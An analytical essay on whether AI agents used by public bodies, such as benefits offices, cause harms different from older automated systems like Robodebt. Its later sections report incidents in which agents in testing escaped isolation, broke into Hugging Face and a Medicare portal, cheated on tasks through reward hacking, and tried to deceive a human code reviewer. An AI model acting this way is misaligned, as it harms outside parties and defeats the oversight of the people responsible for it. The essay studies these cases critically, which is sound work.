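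These measurements depend on what researchers mean by "independent". *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that apparent excess agreement can almost disappear under a different baseline, or with a different choice of models and questions. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated and every question were equally hard, both would be wrong on 4 per cent. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model misses them, each model must get 40 per cent of the hard half wrong. If their errors on that half are still unrelated, both will be wrong on 8 per cent of all questions, twice the first estimate, only because some questions are harder than others.

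When every office refuses the same person, the offices may share a faulty model, or her case may just be difficult. The cause makes no difference to her, but it matters for preventing the refusals. Changing suppliers might help with a shared fault but not with a difficult case, which human officials might also get wrong. None of these measurements compares AI models with the officials or older programs they would replace, and the continuity thesis depends on that comparison.

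Kim and colleagues also tested how correlated errors could affect job applicants. They had 20 models rate real CVs and simulated firms that each interviewed their top 25 per cent of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, around 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, 75 per cent would get none, because the firms would all choose the same applicants. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so these are not rates of wrongful exclusion.

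In a second simulation, the same researchers found an effect that supports the continuity thesis. The simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms, each of which hired one person. A shared model could not reduce the number of people hired, because a firm whose first choice went elsewhere made an offer to someone else. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, since the strongest candidates received several offers and could choose between them.

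A shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Someone who sent 30 was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely with a single shared model. This could benefit poorer applicants, who may have less time to apply.

The reassuring result applies to public services with a fixed number of places, such as social housing, where wrongly refusing one person gives the place to somebody else. It doesn't apply to benefits that everyone who qualifies should receive. If ten hardship funds wrongly refuse a claimant, other claimants don't necessarily gain, and a false debt doesn't make anyone else better off.

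Creel and Hellman prefer to make decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness. That may be technically possible, because *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. But it is hard to defend for a legal entitlement, since two people in the same position would get different answers. For benefits, it would be better to find and correct the shared fault, as was needed in older systems.

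### When appeals exceed the capacity to hear them

In the earlier example of the debt letters, a rise in appeals overwhelmed the tribunal. Another hypothetical example shows when a backlog of appeals starts and how long it lasts. An appeals body can decide 1,000 cases a week and normally receives 600. New software then makes more wrong decisions, and appeals rise.

| Appeals each week | Growth in backlog each week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new appellant |
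|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | None | None | No queue |
| 900 | None | None | No queue |
| 1,100 | 100 | 5,200 | About 5 weeks |
| 1,800 | 800 | 41,600 | About 42 weeks |

If an office can decide 1,000 appeals a week, a rise from 600 to 900 causes no delay, but a smaller rise from 900 to 1,100 creates a queue that grows for as long as the extra cases arrive. The damage therefore depends more on whether appeals exceed 1,000 a week than on the size of the increase. In practice, queues form somewhat before that point because cases arrive unevenly. Some people also give up waiting.

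The delay also lasts longer than the surge. If appeals fell back to 600 a week after a year at 1,800, the body could hear only 400 old cases a week and would need two more years to clear all 41,600. Some people could therefore still be waiting nearly two years after the agency corrected its software.

How much the delay hurts people depends on what happens while they wait. If an agency has wrongly stopped someone's only income, a 42-week wait can lead to eviction, which winning the appeal will not undo. If the agency claims a debt but cannot collect it until the appeal ends, the delay may cause the person little harm beyond worry.

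Courts and tribunals had backlogs long before AI, and the solution is to hire more people, as defenders of the continuity thesis will point out. A long queue still makes some errors permanent, but anything that produces wrong decisions with little effort can cause such a queue, including an ordinary program.

The tribunal received only about 400 Robodebt appeals. If AI tools had helped people to contest one in 20 of the 794,000 debts, it would have received almost 40,000.

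### When the public uses AI on the government

Schneier expects something similar in the courts. Suing is expensive, so filing a lawsuit currently shows that a person is serious. If AI makes lawsuits almost free, he thinks that signal will disappear and people will file more of them than the courts can handle.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) looks for evidence that this has begun. Agentic flooding is a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents and large enough to strain it. The paper counts ordinary chatbots with web search as agents, a much broader definition than the one used for the benefits office's agent.

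The researchers searched for cases in 12 countries, across 13 areas of government such as benefits, tax and justice. They first used a language model to suggest services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. The model then searched the web for evidence on most of these, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. A case had to meet three conditions:

1. There was a plausible way for AI to make requests to the service easier.
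2. The requests had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
3. A government body or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

The study found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials had said that AI was involved in 58 of them, while only outside sources, such as news outlets or professional journals, had said so in the other 26. Requests had become more complex in 90 per cent of cases and more numerous in 60 per cent, and half of the cases showed both changes.

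In 87 per cent of cases, people used language models to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents working through government websites without help. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, received 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely attributed the rise to AI. Some of the letters were over 4,000 pages long.

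Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures over time, and in some of them the increase began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. They looked only for services that might be affected, so their data cannot show how common flooding is. They argue that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have independently made the same mistake of blaming AI. That is reasonable, but the officials may not be fully independent, since they read similar news about AI and can easily recognise its writing style. Officials who want to restrict access also have a reason to blame AI. The Australian government, for example, cited a wave of AI-written requests for official documents when it considered bringing back fees.

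Flooding reverses the roles in the earlier scandals. In those, the state had software and the people it accused had to search for old payslips. Now members of the public have powerful tools and officials are short of time. Some people misuse these tools. In Brazil, applicants for disability benefit have submitted medical certificates made with AI. But Schmitz and colleagues describe most users as acting in good faith, and many may have had valid claims or complaints all along. A flood of appeals against Robodebt would have strained the tribunal, but it might also have forced the government to end the scheme years earlier.

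Defenders of the continuity thesis have two good replies. First, the thesis is about harm that public bodies do with agents, so a surge of requests from the public is not a direct counterexample. Second, governments have dealt with such surges before. Claims companies submitted standard claims in bulk long before ChatGPT, and campaigners have organised mass comments on new regulations. Schmitz and colleagues call the strain so far moderate, less than in some earlier surges, and expect governments to be able to stop most flooding. A 55 per cent rise in cases is serious for a court, but far smaller than the explosion Schneier predicts.

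However, restricting access, the usual way to stop a flood of requests, can bring back an old harm. The quickest restrictions are fees, limits on the number of requests, and in-person appointments. These deter poor people and those who struggle with technology most, while an organised campaign may find a way round them. Someone who lost a benefit because of an agency's software could then lose the chance to appeal because the agency restricted access to stop other people's automated requests. In 14 of the 84 cases, governments had already made access harder. In Japan, for example, officials blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a consultation.

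Governments can instead increase their capacity. In 21 cases they had introduced AI tools in response to flooding, mostly for a single step such as sorting public comments. If an appeals body went further and let a language model recommend decisions, it could clear its backlog, but it might repeat the agency's errors. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people and all of them appeal. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agency's and it misses one error in five, 200 people are left without their benefit. A reviewer using the agency's own model might miss four in five, which would leave 800 without it.

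Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used some language models to mark other models' answers. The marking model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It often overrated models from the same company especially strongly.

Human appeals bodies can also share an agency's mistakes, as the highest Dutch administrative court did with the all-or-nothing repayment rule. But the court had published its interpretation of the law, so lawyers could argue against it. Two copies of a model can give the same wrong answer because of a shared mistake that no one has written down.

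## Whether agents cause harm by choosing their own means

When several offices share a faulty AI model, each gets a wrong answer to a question it meant to ask. Chan and colleagues are more concerned with systems that pursue the goal people set but cause harm through the method they find. If they are right, officials could set a lawful goal, supply correct data and still cause harm in a way that no benefits program did.

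### Why a harmful method differs from a bug

Chan and colleagues wrote partly to dispute the view that developers fully control their software because an algorithm is just a list of instructions. Bugs are a well-known exception, but the paper treats agency as distinct from bugs and mistakes. An operator gives an agent a goal and leaves the method open, so an agent that works well can still reach the goal in a way the operator would have forbidden if anyone had thought of it.

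They compare this to principal-agent theory in economics, where one person delegates a task to another who has different information and incentives. Organisations accept the risk because they benefit from delegating. A system that searches for its own methods can try more of them than a person would think of, and some will be better. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a move that baffled people. An agency that wants unexpected methods that are useful will have trouble ruling out harmful ones.

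One kind of harmful surprise is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Programmers trained a system to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and it left the course and kept circling, collecting points without finishing the race. If a benefits office judged an agent by the number of cases it closed, the agent could do something similar by closing the files of people who were slow to reply. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that reward hacking can increase abruptly with larger models or longer training, because a more capable system finds more loopholes. Unlike most bugs, then, reward hacking may not become less common as the software improves.

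Defenders of the continuity thesis can partly answer this by treating a bad score as another bad rule, since somebody chose to reward points instead of finishing, as somebody in Australia chose income averaging. That answer puts the blame on people, where Chan and colleagues also want it. But anyone with the averaging formula and a pay record could calculate the false debt in advance. A bad score rewards many harmful methods without determining which one the system will use, so officials can predict much less from it about what will happen to a particular claimant.

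### Slow harm and the loss of collective control

Chan and colleagues expect two broad categories of harm from more agentic systems. The first is systemic, delayed harm, which is spread through society and appears long after its cause. Decisions that each seem trivial can add up to damage that is hard to repair. They mention a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also worry about social media systems trained to hold people's attention over long periods, because these systems can score higher by changing what their users want or believe.

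The second category is collective disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to decide together how to govern their community. A government might hand tax policy to an AI system in one step, or many organisations might each hand over a little control without any of them facing enough risk to make it stop. Officials would then find it hard to explain the overall plan behind a long series of decisions, even if they could explain each one. Power might also concentrate in the companies and developers that build the systems.

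Neither category is clearly new. Chan and colleagues concede that automated decision-making already causes diffuse, long-term harm. Australia's apportionment error involved no agent and went unnoticed for 16 years, and officials in Arkansas could not explain a formula much simpler than a language model. So both categories support the continuity thesis more than they weaken it.

In their paper, Chan and colleagues argue that the systems they consider cause harm differently from automated bureaucracy, because these systems choose their own methods and can run for long periods in open-ended settings. They thought research on automated decisions had overlooked such systems simply because few were in public use. Their argument was mostly a forecast in 2023, but several incidents in 2026 provide evidence about it.

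### Two chains of cause

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an unreleased experimental model. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Services Australia runs a website with statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had difficulty getting the figures, took unauthorised actions, and gained access to internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened any patient's records.

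Services Australia succeeded the department that ran Robodebt, so similar officials were the source of the harm in the first case and its target in the second.

| | Robodebt | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recover overpaid benefits and save money | Find a figure for spending on medicines |
| Method | Officials chose income averaging and had it programmed | Nobody specified one |
| Obstacle | The person does not explain a mismatch | The model cannot get the figure |
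| Next step | The software averages the income, as the rule requires | The model takes unauthorised actions that no instruction called for |
| Result | A false debt, identical for anyone with the same records | Access to non-public files, which another attempt might not repeat |
| What would have prevented it | Dropping the rule or getting exact pay dates | Restricting or retraining the model, or repairing the portal |

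Nobody could have predicted a break-in from a question about skin medicines, whereas an official could have calculated the debts that income averaging would produce before sending the first letter. The goal of the task was also harmless, while critics of automated government trace harm to agencies that want to save or recover money.

Ordinary failings still contributed to the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November 2026, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The portal was an old system with a weakness, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Either organisation could have prevented it by conventional means, but correcting a rule about medicines or statistics would not have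 prevented it, because no such rule was at fault.

Robodebt harmed the department's own clients, who at least received a letter or a call from a debt collector. Services Australia, by contrast, had not asked OpenAI for anything and did not know that the model had been in its systems. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might not have come to light without that email.

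OpenAI's account has also changed. It told Services Australia by email that a review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in its public apology later that month it said the model had accessed some. Australia's deputy prime minister said the models had reached only public information at three other Australian agencies and that those visits looked normal. OpenAI then said publicly that its models had accessed those agencies' systems too, though not any individual's crime or medical records.

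Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls the Medicare incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. But the Australian government described the effects as relatively minor, and no member of the public is known to have lost money or privacy. By contrast, Robodebt raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. If "mainly" in the continuity thesis refers to the number of people harmed, the Medicare incident hardly affects the total.

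### Larger incidents in July

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, did more damage. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents the company meant to keep isolated communicated with one another, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

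OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to cheating by agents that got stuck on their tasks and went looking for the answers. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. Many agents went on for days after obtaining the correct answer by cheating, because they assumed in their written reasoning that the test also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

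This case resembles the boat in CoastRunners, which OpenAI uses as an illustration, except that this one harmed other companies. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during training and that the training then rewarded it. A fault in the training therefore helped cause the attack, which supports the view that a bad score is a bad rule. But the fault only made cheating in general more likely. Nothing in it singled out Hugging Face, and a buyer of the finished model could not have found the attack by inspecting the training score.

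Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber security challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who had to approve it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

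| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things it had left behind. The actions are therefore closer to a few connected events than to 19 independent ones, so it would be a mistake to treat these figures as a failure rate of about one in five for Mythos 5 runs.

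AISI names some ordinary causes. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within bounds. The institute had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. This could be called a missing rule, comparable to Australia's bad one, but some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. An office that lets agents choose their methods would also have to forbid every harmful method in advance, including those nobody has thought of. A broad ban on acting outside the task would cover many of them, but only if the agent followed it. During the attack on Hugging Face, some agents carried on even though their written reasoning described their actions as probably unauthorised.

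OpenAI's agents also left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A single post would have been a nuisance at most, and outside researchers reconstructed the episode before OpenAI acknowledged it, so it is a small example of the diffuse, easily overlooked harm that Chan and colleagues expected.

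### The limits of evidence from tests

In all these cases, OpenAI and AISI were training or testing the models with weaker safeguards than the public versions have. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off filters that block misuse. It has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own products, and detecting the attack would not necessarily have stopped it.

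The models in the Hugging Face and AISI tests were also asked to break into software. A model given that instruction is already close to attacking something it should leave alone, and AISI cannot yet say how far its agents' behaviour reflected a belief that the whole situation was fictional. This objection doesn't apply to the Medicare case, where the model had a research question that a junior civil servant might get. That makes it the most relevant of the three cases to ordinary office work, even though it did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face.

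None of the incidents shows how often agents behave this way in normal use. OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs when it found the Medicare breach, so such behaviour could be very rare and still occur many times. The public also depends heavily on OpenAI for the facts. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only the week from 7 to 13 July. The behaviour behind the attack had begun to appear in May.

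### A worm, a loop or a new cause

Some commentators see little that is new here. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris Worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers, intending only to measure the size of the network. A bug made it spread far too fast, and within hours it had disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Both incidents were experiments that got out of control and unintentionally harmed outsiders.

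The comparison works well for the pattern of harm and for the carelessness. A Cornell commission found that Morris had shown "reckless disregard" for the consequences, and many people would say the same of OpenAI. The comparison works less well for the cause, because Morris wrote the worm's method himself, whereas no programmer at OpenAI wrote the attack on Hugging Face. The worm's disaster came from a mistake in his code that an expert could find by reading it, which is a bug under the distinction that Chan and colleagues draw.

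In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to how people describe these events. He explains that an agent is a fairly simple program that asks a language model what to do next, does it, and asks again. If a company repeats this thousands of times without supervision, he says, the result will drift from what the company wanted. He holds the company responsible, and suspects that OpenAI likes dramatic accounts because they make its products seem almost supernatural. He also warns that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story that has little to do with how it produced its answer.

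That warning should make us less confident in any claim about what the agents "wanted" or "knew", including OpenAI's. But Newport had to correct his first explanation of how the agents cooperated. He had described a few main programs handing out subtasks, when OpenAI had been running many hundreds of separate agents. Readers also replied that the attack did not look like drift. The agents kept to a few technical aims for days, and an observer who assumed they were trying to satisfy the test could have predicted much of what they did.

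Newport's argument does not successfully defend the first claim of the continuity thesis, that the causes are the same. Chan and colleagues say explicitly that their idea of agency does not involve consciousness. A loop without consciousness can still select a method that its operator never considered, and Newport says such systems will "of course" do unpredictable things. He has shown that the machinery is simple, but this does not mean that officials could predict its behaviour.

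OpenAI prefers the third reading, and says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company also concluded that the failure was as much one of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) as of security. OpenAI has an interest in this reading, since a new kind of danger is less embarrassing than a badly run laboratory. AISI, which has less reason to overstate the models' abilities, reached a similar view about its own agents, saying they did these things to complete the task.

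The evidence favours treating agents' choice of means as a new cause of harm, in the narrow sense that preventing the harm would have required people to change something other than the instructions. Correcting a faulty instruction would not have been enough, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Better security and supervision, which are both old remedies, might have stopped every one of these incidents, but they would have done so by limiting what the agents could do or by detecting their misbehaviour.

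### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The idea of a normal accident comes from Charles Perrow's 1984 work, which followed the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each event sets off the next so quickly that there is little chance to step in. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults that would be harmless alone will eventually combine into an accident, however well people run it. He concluded that society might need to redesign or abandon some technologies.

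Agents can add to both properties. A thousand agents working in isolation cannot affect one another, but if they can all message one another, 499,500 pairs might interact. OpenAI had tried to keep most of its agents apart. The agents partly created the complexity at Hugging Face themselves, which is unusual, because people normally build the connections in a nuclear plant or a stock exchange.

Although the theory is more than 40 years old, applying it to these incidents counts against the continuity thesis, which compares agents with automated bureaucracy. Robodebt, the best-known benefit scandal, was not a normal accident, because the software did what officials had designed it to do, one rule caused most of the damage, and the government had three years of warnings in which to stop. If the agent incidents were normal accidents, they had a different kind of cause and would be closer to the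 Flash Crash.

It is also doubtful that these agent accidents are "normal" in Perrow's sense. His claim is about accidents that good management cannot prevent, and the management here was not good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. One of its teams had seen agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not grasp what it meant. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. To show that agent accidents are normal in Perrow's sense, someone would have to find them in an organisation that had heeded its warnings. Until then, "normal accident" is mostly a label that people could apply afterwards to almost any failure of a complicated system.

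### From test laboratories to benefits offices

The continuity thesis is about how public bodies use agents, but in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases the operator was a private company, and Services Australia was a victim. In 2025 the agency's chief executive said there were "no current plans to use AI" in decisions about entitlements, as Information Age reported, although Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (2025) leaves room for broader use in future. AISI is the exception, because it is part of the British government and its agents tried to deceive members of the public, but it was testing software rather than deciding benefit claims.

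A well-designed benefits system would lack much of what made the incidents alarming. Its agent would be tightly restricted, with little room to invent a method, no open internet access and no instruction to break into anything. An office that gave its agent wide access to other agencies' databases would be closer to the test conditions, but the agent might cause harm more by cutting corners than by hacking. If the tax office refused to release a record, for example, the agent might take the same information from a health file that its login could open.

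The incidents are most relevant to offices that set impossible tasks. Suppose the claimants of one office really owe A$6 million, and its managers tell an agent to recover A$10 million. A fixed program can raise only the false debts that its formula produces, and then it stops. A persistent agent might keep looking for ways to collect the other A$4 million, which nobody owes. Governments do set targets like this, and meeting Robodebt's target depended on pursuing many people who owed little or nothing.

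## Whether officials can still slow or stop a harmful system

An agent that keeps looking for money nobody owes will do the most damage in an office where nobody notices or can stop it. In older agencies, the staff who handled the files could sometimes notice such mistakes and stop them. They could see that a claimant had changed jobs, leave a doubtful case at the bottom of the pile, complain to a manager, tell a journalist or refuse to sign. If agents handle the files instead, the state may lose this informal check. That would affect the test of remedy even if the harm were familiar.

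### From judging cases to maintaining software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch agencies that handled thousands of similar cases gradually stopped using officials to decide them. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials who deal with the public judge each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through a computer that does much of the assessment. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the routine cases, and the remaining staff design it, maintain it or answer complaints.

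The main example is student grants. Officials once knew many of the applicants and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. In the mid-1960s, officials began using computers to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officers did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the agency replaced these officers with people who typed the information from forms into the computer, and later the students entered the data themselves. Staff considered a case only if the student objected.

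Speeding fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could drop the case, and a judge could consider the circumstances. Then the government introduced fixed penalties and a central collection agency, which used data from roadside cameras. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine if a road sign was missing. At first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notices, as Australian officials later did with Robodebt's letters.

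The last column of this table extends Bovens and Zouridis's scheme to AI agents.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what assesses the case | An official | A computer, with an official's help | Software with fixed rules | Software that chooses many of its own steps |
| Room for judgement in the case | Ample | Little | None | Depends on how tightly the agency restricts the agent |
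| Staff involvement in routine cases | Full | Partial | None | None, or approval at the end |
| Who has most influence on results | Case managers | Production managers | System designers | System designers and the company that trained the model |

Like a street-level official, an agent can decide which records matter and how to read an unusual letter. But as in a system-level bureaucracy, no member of staff has to handle the case. Agents could therefore bring back case-by-case discretion without the official who used to exercise it, whom a colleague or a court could question.

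That official did not always protect people. Dutch staff gave some girls smaller grants on the grounds that girls could sew their own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis think automation removed much of this arbitrary treatment but risked another kind, in which rigid rules leave out facts that ought to count.

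Software first took over work governed by laws with an if-then structure, because these are easy to turn into code. Laws that tell an official to weigh several interests are much harder to code, but language models can at least attempt to apply them. Agents may therefore make the most difference in work where officials still use their judgement, such as assessing disability support or investigating suspected fraud. They cannot replace case officers where a program already calculates the benefit, because those officers left years ago.

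### Why governments may become harder to restrain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that states lose part of their reason to serve their citizens when they need fewer of them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army and police. The paper suggests that a state's dependence on its citizens may matter even more than elections. Even a dictator needs security forces, and their members can refuse an order.

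A "rentier state" lives off income such as oil revenue, so it needs less tax from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect by doing the work of officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Governments might adopt it because it may be cheaper and more consistent than people. As long as it stays under control, it also doesn't take bribes, build up its own power base or object on principle, so a government that uses it to replace corruptible officials also loses people who might have objected.

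In an invented example, the managers of a benefits office introduce an unlawful rule, and each of 100 officers independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing to apply it. About half the files go unprocessed. The managers then replace the officers with an agent that any one of five engineers can instruct. If each engineer is as likely to refuse as each officer was, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the rule will almost certainly be applied to every file.

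Real colleagues influence one another. If the office needed all five engineers to cooperate, one refusal would stop it. An agent might also decline the task, because developers train language models to refuse some requests. But a false debt can look like routine paperwork, and the office could reword the instruction or buy a different model.

The loss may also be hard to reverse. Peterson models a government that wants to misuse a regulator, and finds that a temporary push to modernise can have lasting effects. A later, well-meaning government inherits procedures built around AI and may struggle to undo them. A benefits office in that position would also have to recruit and train people for work that nobody there had done for years.

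This argument is stronger as a warning about the long term than as a forecast for the next several years, the period that matters most for the continuity thesis. The more extreme outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment* require AI to do most government work and much of the work in the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* also says less about people on benefits than about citizens in general. Claimants pay relatively little tax and have few ways to put pressure on an agency, and agencies with thousands of human staff have treated them badly.

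### The people who objected to Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of whether staff can stop a harmful system, because people inside the government objected to it. The Royal Commission's report describes several warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law. In 2018 the same department consulted an outside law firm, which advised in a draft that averaging could not be used this way. The department never had the draft finalised.

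Staff who dealt with the debts objected too. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services about the errors she was seeing. The scheme continued until November 2019.

Defenders of the continuity thesis can reasonably conclude that agents would not remove much of a safeguard, because officials had already failed to stop harmful systems. The Dutch and Michigan scandals support this conclusion, since staff took part in many of the wrong decisions.

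However, Robodebt's critics could no longer hold up a case by not working on it. Under the older process, an officer with doubts could ask for payslips or leave the file alone. Once the software raised debts without an officer, Taylor could only try to persuade her superiors. The warnings failed partly because the department no longer needed the agreement of the people who gave them.

An ordinary program was enough to remove that power, so losing it is not a harm new to AI agents. But agents could also remove it from work that ordinary programs could not do. A state might reject a formula like Arkansas's as too crude to replace its nurses' assessments, but still accept an agent that could read medical notes and interview patients.

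Staff can also help expose harm after it has happened. The Royal Commission could question officials under oath about who had warned whom, and it obtained their emails. An agent's logs could be more complete than an official's memory, provided the agency kept them. But they would not record what a manager had said in a meeting, and an agent would not go to a journalist out of shame at its work, as an official might.

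### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The usual response to these worries is to have an official review the software's output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to overrule it, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful". Green finds that people do not reliably catch an algorithm's errors. He also argues that these policies make faulty systems look safer than they are and let agencies and sellers avoid responsibility.

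Early evidence also supported this. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of the problem, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that the screen-level bureaucracy, which keeps an official in each case, may be the worst of the three arrangements.

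Later experiments have tested reviewers more directly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The researchers assigned them to three groups:

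- 460 people had no AI advice.
- 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

The researchers warned the third group that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. This group was still as likely to follow its model's advice as the second group was to follow the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An official whose managers have a savings target could face the same conflict.

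The reviewers often went against the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed it in 55 per cent of cases, while choosing between the two applicants by coin toss would have matched it about half the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission unit that summarised the study, says the reviewers "largely ignored AI advice". However, they did not reject the discriminatory advice more often than the fair advice.

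Another experiment found much more deference to AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 people in the United States screened equally qualified applicants for 16 kinds of job. Without AI, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice moderately favoured one group, they followed it, and when it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased.

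Bias is especially hard to catch because a reviewer sees one decision at a time, and each may look reasonable on its own. A wrong wage on a benefit file should be easier to spot, provided the official opens the original pay record. Whether they do depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if this took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

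People who know the job seem less prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without it. The four without it had all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the other nine had used online workers, who had little knowledge of the task and good reason to finish quickly. Green's conclusion may therefore be too pessimistic about experienced officials with time to check the output, although an overloaded official might behave more like the online workers.

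*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found that members of the American public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The experiment also counted how often people rejected correct advice, but it did not test whether they noticed when the system had missed something. Such omissions matter for agents because an agent that overlooks a letter about a claimant's redundancy may produce a tidy summary that gives a reviewer no reason to be suspicious.

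None of these experiments had benefits officials review an agent's work over several months, and a reviewer's attention may decline in that time. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says his research found that people relied more on AI over time when it gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when it began to make mistakes. His opinion piece gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

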